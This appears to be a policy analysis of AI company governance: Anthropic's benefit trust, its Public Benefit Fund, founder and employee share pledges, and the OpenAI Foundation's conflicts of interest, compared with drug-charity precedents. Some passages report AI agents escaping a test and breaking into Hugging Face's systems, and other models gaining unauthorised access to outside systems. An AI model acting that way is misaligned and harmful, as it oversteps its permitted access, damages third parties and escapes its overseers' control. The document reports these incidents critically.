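Under the trust agreement, the company can also go to court if the trustees neglect their duties, as can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. The public, whom the trust is supposed to protect, has no such right. For the OpenAI Foundation, state attorneys general can go to court on the public's behalf.

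### Whether having nothing to gain is enough

The case for the trust is that its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. If delaying a model reduced Anthropic's share price by 1 percent from the $83 offer price, Dario and Daniela Amodei would each lose about $200 million on paper. The trustees would lose nothing, so they can judge the delay on its merits. The OpenAI Foundation's directors would have to weigh a loss to their charity if a similar delay reduced OpenAI's value.

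This rule covers the trustees but not the directors, who make the decisions. Both Amodeis sit on the board, and each owns stock worth about $20 billion at the offer price. The trust can offset their influence only through the directors it elects.

Trustees may also have interests other than shares. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). When he joined the trust, Anthropic quoted Shah praising his background in law and international affairs, which is also useful to the company. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his conduct as a trustee. But a trustee who might later work for the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives, and a ban on such moves for a few years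 would remove that reason.

Shah and Fontaine both run nonprofits, and Anthropic, its founders and its staff plan to give away very large sums. A large gift to either nonprofit would benefit a trustee's employer without breaking a rule against personal financial interest. Matheny's resignation over RAND suggests that the early trustees took such conflicts seriously. A rule that trustees' organisations may not accept Anthropic money would be clearer than relying on each trustee to recognise a conflict.

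Frazier worried about the trustees' character, calling the choice of five people to oversee such decisions "a gamble of sorts". He also noted that the founders had helped select the first trustees, which could preserve the mission or weaken the trustees' independence. Four of the original five have since left, so the founders' influence now comes mostly through the successors those trustees chose and the advice trustees take from the company. Trustees who depend on executives for information may come to see a decision as the executives do.

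Mowshowitz doubts the trust for a different reason. He expects it to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The current membership supports his view. Christiano was the only original trustee whose career was in AI safety research, and the four trustees at the time of the listing came from global health, national security, economics and physics. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar complaint about the board, to which the trust chose at least one director with no visible focus on existential risk.

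Expertise in other fields has some value. In its 2023 explanation, Anthropic cited the risks banks create for the whole financial system as an example of harm that companies impose on outsiders, and Bernanke ran the Federal Reserve during the 2008 crisis. Stubbs belongs to a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence. Such people may be better than AI researchers at telling a chief executive that he is wrong. But they are less likely to notice on their own that a safety test is inadequate, so the information they receive matters more.

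In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic plays down the dangers of AI, will not slow its most advanced work unless the rest of the industry does too, and plans to use AI to build better AI because it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. A trust focused on safety might challenge these positions. A trustee could also accept them all, since a company that falls behind has less influence over how others behave. But Anthropic created the trust to deal with these long-range questions, and the trustees have not explained publicly how they judged them.

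Contracts also limit what any board can do. Zinner reports that Anthropic has commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026. The company kept about $117 billion from its share sales, so it could survive a short product delay, but a long pause would be much harder no matter who elected the directors.

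### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund in October 2026 and put 846.8 million shares into it, equal to 5 percent of the company. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes the fund as a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. The shares are Class N and become ordinary voting shares if the fund sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

The fund is a business subsidiary of Anthropic, so the 5 percent payout rule does not apply to it. Until the fund gives something away, the shares it holds remain inside a company that Anthropic owns. Anthropic has promised more detail about the fund's governance but has not announced a timetable for gifts. The trust has no role in running the fund, according to Kahn, but the directors the trust elects oversee Anthropic, which owns it.

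Anthropic has mentioned large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people as possible uses of the fund. ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that the company gave AI's effect on jobs as an example of a problem that may need "bolder approaches". Paying workers who lose their jobs to AI would be an unusual and generous use of corporate money, and it might also be politically useful to a company that sells AI.

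Anthropic's board may add another 2 percent of the company to the fund each time the company's value rises 50 percent above a baseline. The technology news site TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 offer price, so the first increase could come at $124.50 a share. The fund's existing shares would then be worth about $105 billion, and another 2 percent would add about $42 billion if the share count stayed the same. A 50 percent rise in the share price could more than double the fund's value, from $70 billion to almost $148 billion.

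This gives the public a larger share if the company is extraordinarily successful, and it dilutes other shareholders. It also makes the fund more sensitive to growth than an ordinary shareholding would be, so directors who cared only about the good the fund could do would have more reason to push up the share price. The increases are optional, though, and the board could decline to make them if the growth had done too much harm.

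### Employees' donations and founders' pledges

About half of Anthropic's employees pledge shares to charity through a company matching programme. Anthropic gives three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each pledged by newer staff. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock, which the company would match with about $53 billion. At those match rates, around two-thirds of the pledged stock would have come from people entitled to the higher match.

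The seven founders have each promised to give away 80 percent of their shares. The table shows the value of all these commitments at three prices from the first week of trading. The employee figures are based on TechCrunch's estimates, scaled to the other prices.

| $ billion | $83 (offer price) | $87.64 (close on 23 November) | $95 (early trading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 70 | 74 | 80 |
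| Employees' pledges | 20 | 21 | 23 |
| Anthropic's match | 46 | 49 | 53 |
| **Total without founders** | **136** | **144** | **156** |
| Founders' pledges | 112 | 118 | 128 |

Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, and the middle total without the founders equals nearly a quarter of that. This total can shrink quickly. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $87.64 two trading days later. That drop cut the value of the fund alone by about $20 billion, more than four times the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's reserves.

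Anthropic said that roughly 20 percent of its shares would go to the "public good", before any increases to the fund. The published figures total closer to 18 percent, and the founders' pledges make up almost half of that. Those pledges are the least certain part, because Anthropic's filing describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They are not legally binding, and the founders have not decided the timing, amounts or recipients.

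At the offer price, a founder who kept the promise would still own about $4 billion of stock, compared with about $20 billion for one who broke it. The founders' special share removes one excuse for delay, since they don't lose control by giving. They could remove most of the remaining doubt about whether they will keep the promise by irrevocably moving shares into charities as soon as the sale restrictions allow.

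Those restrictions, known as lockups, prevent holders from selling or giving away stock for a time after a listing. Most holders face a lockup of up to 180 days, which runs to mid-May 2027 but could end sooner, after the company reports its first-quarter results. The founders' lockup can last up to 365 days, although some of their shares may be released about halfway through. Many employees will put their shares in donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. The law does not require a yearly payout from these accounts, so the money may take years to reach a working charity.

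Together these commitments partly reconnect control with money. The trustees have no say over the gifts, but the founders, who elect three directors and run the company, expect to give away most of their fortunes. At the offer price, a decision that lowered Anthropic's value by 1 percent would cut the total that the fund, the staff and the founders could give by about $2.5 billion. Even a founder with no interest in personal wealth could hesitate over such a decision, just as a charity that spends all its royalties on research could hesitate to reduce them.

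### Charities that expect Anthropic's money

The gifts so far have been small compared with the pledges. Anthropic promised $50 million through 2027 to an account at the San Francisco Foundation for local nonprofits, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a shelter and two other groups. It committed $200 million to study and address AI's effects on work. It also pledged $150 million to Claude Corps, which places early-career workers at nonprofits to help the organisations use AI. Claude Corps may help those nonprofits, and it will also get them used to tools that Anthropic sells.

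Groups that work on AI policy are in a more delicate position because they may want rules that would cost their donor money. In 2026 Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Anthropic favours some safeguards, so the group may have agreed with the company before the gift, as may be true of many patient groups that accept drug company money. A better test of the gift's influence would be whether the group backs a proposal that its stated principles support and Anthropic opposes.

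AI safety organisations that hope for gifts of shares face pressure from both the share price and the donor, and the share price is probably the weaker of the two. Suppose such a group expects 100,000 shares, worth $8.3 million at the offer price, and publishes research that lowers Anthropic's value by 1 percent. It loses $83,000. If the donor takes offence and gives nothing, it loses the whole $8.3 million. Selling the shares on receipt would remove the pressure from the share price but not the pressure from the donor.

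Employees are a safer source of money than the company in this respect, because there are many of them and a critical report is unlikely to offend them all. But a group that relied on donations from hundreds of Anthropic staff would still have donors who mostly share their employer's view of AI. It could limit the share of its income that comes from people connected with any one AI company, and publish that share so readers of its research can take it into account.

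Criticism of the trust has continued so far, even where one might expect silence. Several of the sharpest attacks appeared on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers include many people who work for or donate to AI safety charities. But individuals wrote those posts, some under pseudonyms. An organisation with salaries to pay has more to lose by speaking out, and most of the money has yet to arrive.

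Charities can also hold Anthropic stock without the votes that normally come with it. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports from exhibits to the company's filing that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities. This changes no outcome because the founders already control the general vote, but those charities cannot use their shares to express disagreement with the chief executive.

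Funders that invested early have a different conflict. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has been a major funder of AI safety work, and Moskovitz was among Anthropic's first investors. When a funder has money in an AI company, its grantees may wonder whether they will lose their next grant if their research damages the company, even if the funder would never withhold it for that reason. Before November 2026 such an investor could say that private shares were hard to sell, but keeping the stock will be a choice once the lockups end.

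## How far the drug cases apply to AI companies

The OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and the charities they fund all stand to gain if an AI company becomes more valuable. Drug charities have been in a similar position for decades, and their record suggests an argument about how holders of AI stakes will behave:

1. The holder of a stake gains when the company earns more.
2. The holder's mission may sometimes require the company to earn less, for example by delaying a model or accepting regulation.
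3. Charities with a stake in a company have tended to side with it.
4. Organisations with a stake in an AI company will therefore tend to side with it too.

It is easy to show that some charities and trusts with stakes in AI companies have a conflict of interest, but the drug cases give much weaker support to the prediction about how they will behave.

### Which AI holders gain when the company earns more

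The first premise is true of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders, but not of Anthropic's trustees, who own no shares.

Even for the OpenAI Foundation, the incentive varies from one decision to another. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's royalty was a percentage of each year's sales, so a price cut would have reduced its next payment. A share's value instead depends on profits expected over many years. Delaying a model by three months may cost shareholders almost nothing if customers wait, or a great deal if they sign long contracts with a competitor.

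Caution can also protect a company's value. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the company, reports that California's attorney general began investigating OpenAI after its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also reports that in October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Even a foundation that cared only about the value of its shares would have wanted the agents to be better contained.

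### When the mission would cost the company money

OpenAI's Charter commits it to helping a safety-conscious rival that nears AGI first. The equivalent for the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation would have been a promise that Vertex would abandon Kalydeco and help a competitor. The OpenAI Foundation could therefore face a much larger financial sacrifice for its mission than any drug charity has.

Smaller conflicts have already arisen. Zico Kolter, who chairs the foundation's safety committee, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes the testimony, also reports that OpenAI paused some training and testing when its Astra model approached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability.

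Regulation is a less clear example. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked California's governor for stricter safety rules, including shutdown controls and independent audits. A company may welcome rules that also bind its competitors. The conflict is strongest when a rule or delay would hold back only one company.

### Whether holders have favoured the company

Drug charities with stakes have seldom opposed their companies in public, but their stakes explain little of this. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation was as cautious about Vertex's list price after it sold its last royalties as it had been before. Patients with no financial interest in Relyvrio pressed for its approval at least as hard as the ALS Association did. Wellcome cut the price of AZT while the Wellcome Trust still owned most of the company, though probably because of protests.

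The most innocent of these explanations does not apply to AI. The ALS Association could say that its members wanted the drug, but the OpenAI Foundation is meant to benefit all of humanity, and not everyone wants the next model released quickly. If the foundation approved a dangerous release, its mission would be a much weaker defense than the ALS Association's was.

Other explanations apply easily to AI companies. Years of shared work may have led the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation to see prices as Vertex did, and the OpenAI Foundation could come to share its company's views in a similar way, since nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board. At the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part that "ensures safety". That description is odd because the foundation has a committee that can halt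 a release.

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compared Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have different legal structures. She concluded that all three put money first when it conflicts with their mission. She blamed the cost of AI, which forces companies to keep raising funds. Anthropic, for instance, made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

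If Lévesque is right, a charitable stake cannot be the main cause, because no charity controls Google. Her conclusion would also mean that Anthropic's trustees, who have nothing to gain, have made little difference. But her "all" is probably too strong, given the delays that Kolter described. Those delays are limited evidence against her claim, since Kolter also said that nobody had resisted them, and the public does not know whether executives had wanted to release the models sooner.

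The security failures support the same conclusion as Lévesque's comparison. Not For Private Gain reports that Anthropic's and Meta's models also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, although it describes OpenAI's incident as arguably the most serious. Meta has no charitable owner, so haste and competition are more likely causes than an endowment.

The OpenAI Foundation's spending raises a more specific concern. In June 2026 the foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that will help American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appear to have paid for their partnerships out of company funds. If OpenAI would otherwise have done the same, the foundation's gift saved the company money and added nothing to the cause.

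Its grants have not silenced every recipient, however. PICO California, a network of faith and community groups in the Eyes on OpenAI coalition, received $450,000 from the foundation. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the grant put no unusual limits on advocacy and that PICO planned to stay in the coalition. PICO may have felt free to stay because it did not depend on the foundation.

The drug cases therefore suggest only that charities and trusts with stakes in AI companies will probably seldom oppose those companies, and that money will be one of several reasons.

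### The value of giving at a 26 percent stake

A charity could accept the conflict and argue that its giving does more good than the extra revenue does harm. This is true if *v* > *h* / *r*, the condition given earlier, where *r* is the charity's share of each extra dollar, *v* the good it does with a dollar and *h* the harm that comes with earning one. With *r* at 0.26, *v* must be more than about 3.8 times *h*. This assumes that the extra revenue costs the company nothing to earn. If only 40 cents of each extra dollar were profit, the foundation's share would be about 10 cents and *v* would have to be nearly 10 times *h*.

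The harm from a high drug price depends mostly on who pays, and researchers can estimate it. An extra dollar of AI revenue usually comes from selling more, or sooner, to customers who think the product is worth the money. The harm from those sales falls on other people, and much of it may be a small chance of a very large loss.

Suppose releasing a model six months early earns an extra $10 billion in profit but also raises the chance of an accident costing $10 trillion. The table shows how much good the foundation would have to do with each dollar to offset the added risk, ignoring the benefit to users.

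| Added chance of the accident | Expected harm | *h* | *v* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | 1 | 3.8 |
| 1 in 100 | $100 billion | 10 | 38 |

Almost any grant would justify the release in the top row, and almost none would in the bottom row. Nobody can measure which row a real model belongs in. Paul Christiano's estimate of the risk of losing control of AI covers the whole industry, and dividing it among individual releases would be guesswork. Delaying one model also prevents less harm if a rival is about to release a similar one.

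The foundation also cannot reduce *h* by counting only some of the people affected, because it is a charity for all of humanity. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, by contrast, could argue that its duty was to patients and that insurers paid most of the price.

The value of *v* is also doubtful. The foundation's commitments in 2026 were well under 1 percent of its wealth, so a shortage of money is not limiting its giving. An extra billion dollars of share value would do no good until the foundation spent it. Not For Private Gain found the pace surprising because Sam Altman expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Anyone who believes that forecast should value a grant made now far above one made in ten years.

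### How AI companies differ from drug companies

Unlike the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, the OpenAI Foundation has both income and control. This makes it more responsible for what the company does, but also better able to protect its mission. Acting on the mission costs it less than it would cost a sole owner, because other shareholders bear about three-quarters of any loss. Those shareholders also have less reason to complain than Novo Nordisk's would. Darryll Jones argues that people who buy shares in a public benefit corporation have accepted that it may give up profit for its public purpose.

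Nearly all of the OpenAI Foundation's assets depend on one company. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation was in a similar position just before it sold its royalties in 2014, when they made up about 85 percent of its wealth, valued at the sale price. But it also raised more than $100 million a year from the public and could have carried on without Vertex, while OpenAI's nonprofit received almost nothing from donors in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation therefore has more to lose, which increases the pressure to protect the company.

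An expensive drug mainly affects patients and the people who share their insurance, but AI can harm people who have no dealings with the company that makes it. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's decisions about testing, yet around 700 agents took part in the attack on it. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June and advised that stopping it "was not required". People harmed like this have no contract to enforce and may not learn of the danger until afterwards, so they put less pressure on a charity or trust with a stake in an AI company than patients put on a drug charity.

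Anyone who doubted the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's view of Trikafta's price could compare it with ICER's published estimate. No equivalent body publishes when an AI model becomes safe to release, so a charity or trust with a stake in an AI company can defend its judgment more easily, whether that judgment is good or bad. Attorneys general, unlike ICER, can take the charity to court. Kurie points out that this outside check exists because a charity owns the company, and that an ordinary public benefit corporation has no comparable safeguard.

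Finally, a drug charity achieves a large part of its purpose when a good drug reaches patients. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it, so the company could succeed commercially while the mission failed. The foundation therefore has less reason than a drug charity to treat the company's success as its own. The difference between the two is hard to police because the mission is so broad that, as Kurie observes, it could justify almost any decision.

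### Comparisons with Hershey, Novo Nordisk and health insurers

Writers who have compared OpenAI with older charities have mostly chosen charities that control a company. Kurie treats the Hershey Trust as a cautionary example because the state stepped in only after a public campaign, and he thinks California will need the same pressure to act on OpenAI. According to Jones, the Financial Times also compared OpenAI with Hershey but saw a risk to investors, because an attorney general who responds to public anger may override shareholders' wishes.

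Critics of OpenAI reject the comparison with the Novo Nordisk Foundation. They told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the Danish foundation has a fully independent board, established habits of openness, and large, predictable grants. "Fully independent" is an overstatement, because the foundation's chair had become the company's chair two months earlier. But the OpenAI Foundation shares nine directors with its company, so the critics are right that the difference is large.

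A deeper weakness of the Danish comparison is that the Danish foundation controls Novo Nordisk mainly for income, while OpenAI's nonprofit also wants influence over the company's conduct. Eldar and Ørberg argue that companies controlled mainly for income carry a fairly low risk of mission drift, but that a company that a nonprofit controls for the sake of its conduct needs stronger protection against outside investors. Danish foundations' record of running profitable companies is therefore little help in predicting whether one would halt a profitable product.

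Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation prefers the precedent of California's nonprofit health insurers. When these became for-profit companies in the 1990s, their charitable assets went to new foundations such as the California Endowment, each governed separately from the company that had generated the money. The same arrangement would make the OpenAI Foundation a far more independent grant-maker. But the insurers' foundations did not need to supervise the insurers' products. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a similar arrangement, in which a separate charity would hold a minority stake and have no control, and many of the company's critics opposed it for that reason.

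### Safeguards an AI holder could use

Contract terms work best when the charity agrees on them early. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation lost its best chance to limit Vertex's prices years before Vertex set any. Funders of new AI companies could ask for outside testing, or for limits on changing safety rules, before they invest. But a start-up with many willing investors may take somebody else's money instead.

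The OpenAI Foundation seems to have made little use of a valuable contract term. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the foundation's board has the final say on which company staff and technology it reasonably needs. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Hiring a permanent team for the safety committee would cost almost nothing beside $167 billion.

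A contract is also more durable than a company's own policy. OpenAI promised in its safety framework of April 2025 to review the document at least once a year and to set out safeguards before any model reached the critical level. It classed Astra as critical for hacking without having done so, and only then began updating the framework. The foundation could write such rules into its agreement with the company, so the company could not loosen them on its own. Strict rules might hold back a harmless model, so the committee would need the power to grant exceptions and a duty to publish them.

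Disclosure takes little effort and would help more here than it did at the FDA, where experts could examine the trial data. The public learned of the committee's two formal requests for delay because Kolter had to testify in a lawsuit. The foundation could explain each decision after the model's release, when most commercial secrets have lost their value. After a stock-market listing, news of a delay could move the share price, which is a reason to publish on a fixed schedule.

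Independent directors would address the causes of deference unrelated to the foundation's shares. Danish companies did best when they shared one or two directors with their foundation. For OpenAI to have only two shared directors, seven of the OpenAI Foundation's directors would have to leave either its board or the company's. The foundation would lose some knowledge of the business, and disputes between the boards would become more likely. Altman's dismissal in 2023 shows that such disputes can go badly for the nonprofit, so new directors would also need their own staff and lawyers.

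Directors' personal interests also matter. The directors David Vélez and Robin Vince run companies that are OpenAI customers. Taylor runs Sierra, a business partner of OpenAI. The *OpenAI Report Card* says that the director Adam D'Angelo owned shares in the chip maker Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it. Selling the foundation's shares would not remove these interests. The company's board decides which of its own directors count as independent, and an outside body could do that more credibly.

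Trustees without a financial interest are the only safeguard that completely removes the conflict over the company's value, and Anthropic already has them. The OpenAI Foundation could adopt this safeguard by giving its Class N shares, which carry the power to appoint directors, to a separate charity that owned no ordinary shares. The foundation would keep the money and make grants. The new charity would need a guaranteed budget and its own right of access to the company's staff and information, or it would be as dependent on executives as Anthropic's trustees may be. It should also be supervised by the attorneys general, unlike Anthropic's trust.

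### Selling shares without giving up control

A gradual sale would weaken the financial conflict while leaving the foundation's board in charge. If the foundation sold half its ordinary shares, a 1 percent fall in OpenAI's value would cost it about $1.6 billion at the valuation OpenAI is seeking, instead of $3.25 billion. A timetable fixed years ahead would stop directors from delaying sales whenever they expected the price to rise.

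The obvious objection to selling shares is that a charity may give up the votes that protect its mission. Not For Private Gain, a 2025 letter from a group of former employees and lawyers, argued that control over AGI mattered so much to OpenAI's mission that giving it up would breach the nonprofit's duty. The legal scholar Rose Chan Loui made a related point in an interview with 80,000 Hours, whose summary suggests that control could be "priceless" to the mission, in which case no sale price would compensate for losing it.

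This objection is strong against selling the Class N shares but weak against selling the ordinary shares. The ordinary shares only help the foundation protect directors whom other shareholders want to remove, and its 26 percent is already less than the third it would need to block such a vote alone. If it sold all its ordinary shares, shareholders could remove up to a third of the directors in a year, but the foundation would still choose their replacements. Repeated removals could weaken a board that took safety seriously, so the foundation might reasonably keep some ordinary shares as a defence.

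Anthropic's listing suggests that investors will buy shares in a company controlled by a body with no money at risk. They valued Anthropic at about $1.4 trillion, although a trust that owns no shares elects four of its seven directors.

The warrant is a more awkward problem because it rewards risk, and the ordinary shares offset that incentive. If the foundation sold 80 percent of its ordinary shares and kept the warrant, the warrant would be worth roughly as much as the remaining shares, and a gamble on enormous growth would look more attractive. The foundation should therefore reduce the warrant at least as fast as the shares, by selling it or exchanging it for a fixed sum.

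A proposal from OpenAI may soon test whose interests its directors put first. The company has suggested that several AI companies each give the US government a 5 percent stake, but has not said whether its own stake would come from new shares or from existing shareholders, including the foundation. If OpenAI issued new shares, the foundation's holding would fall from 26 to about 24.7 percent, a loss of about $16 billion at the valuation OpenAI is seeking. If the foundation supplied the whole stake, it would bear the entire loss of $62.5 billion.

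The planned listing matters even more for control. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's right to halt releases will survive the listing. No change can weaken the foundation's special shares without its approval, so it can insist on that confirmation. It should do so before it sells ordinary shares, while it still has their votes.
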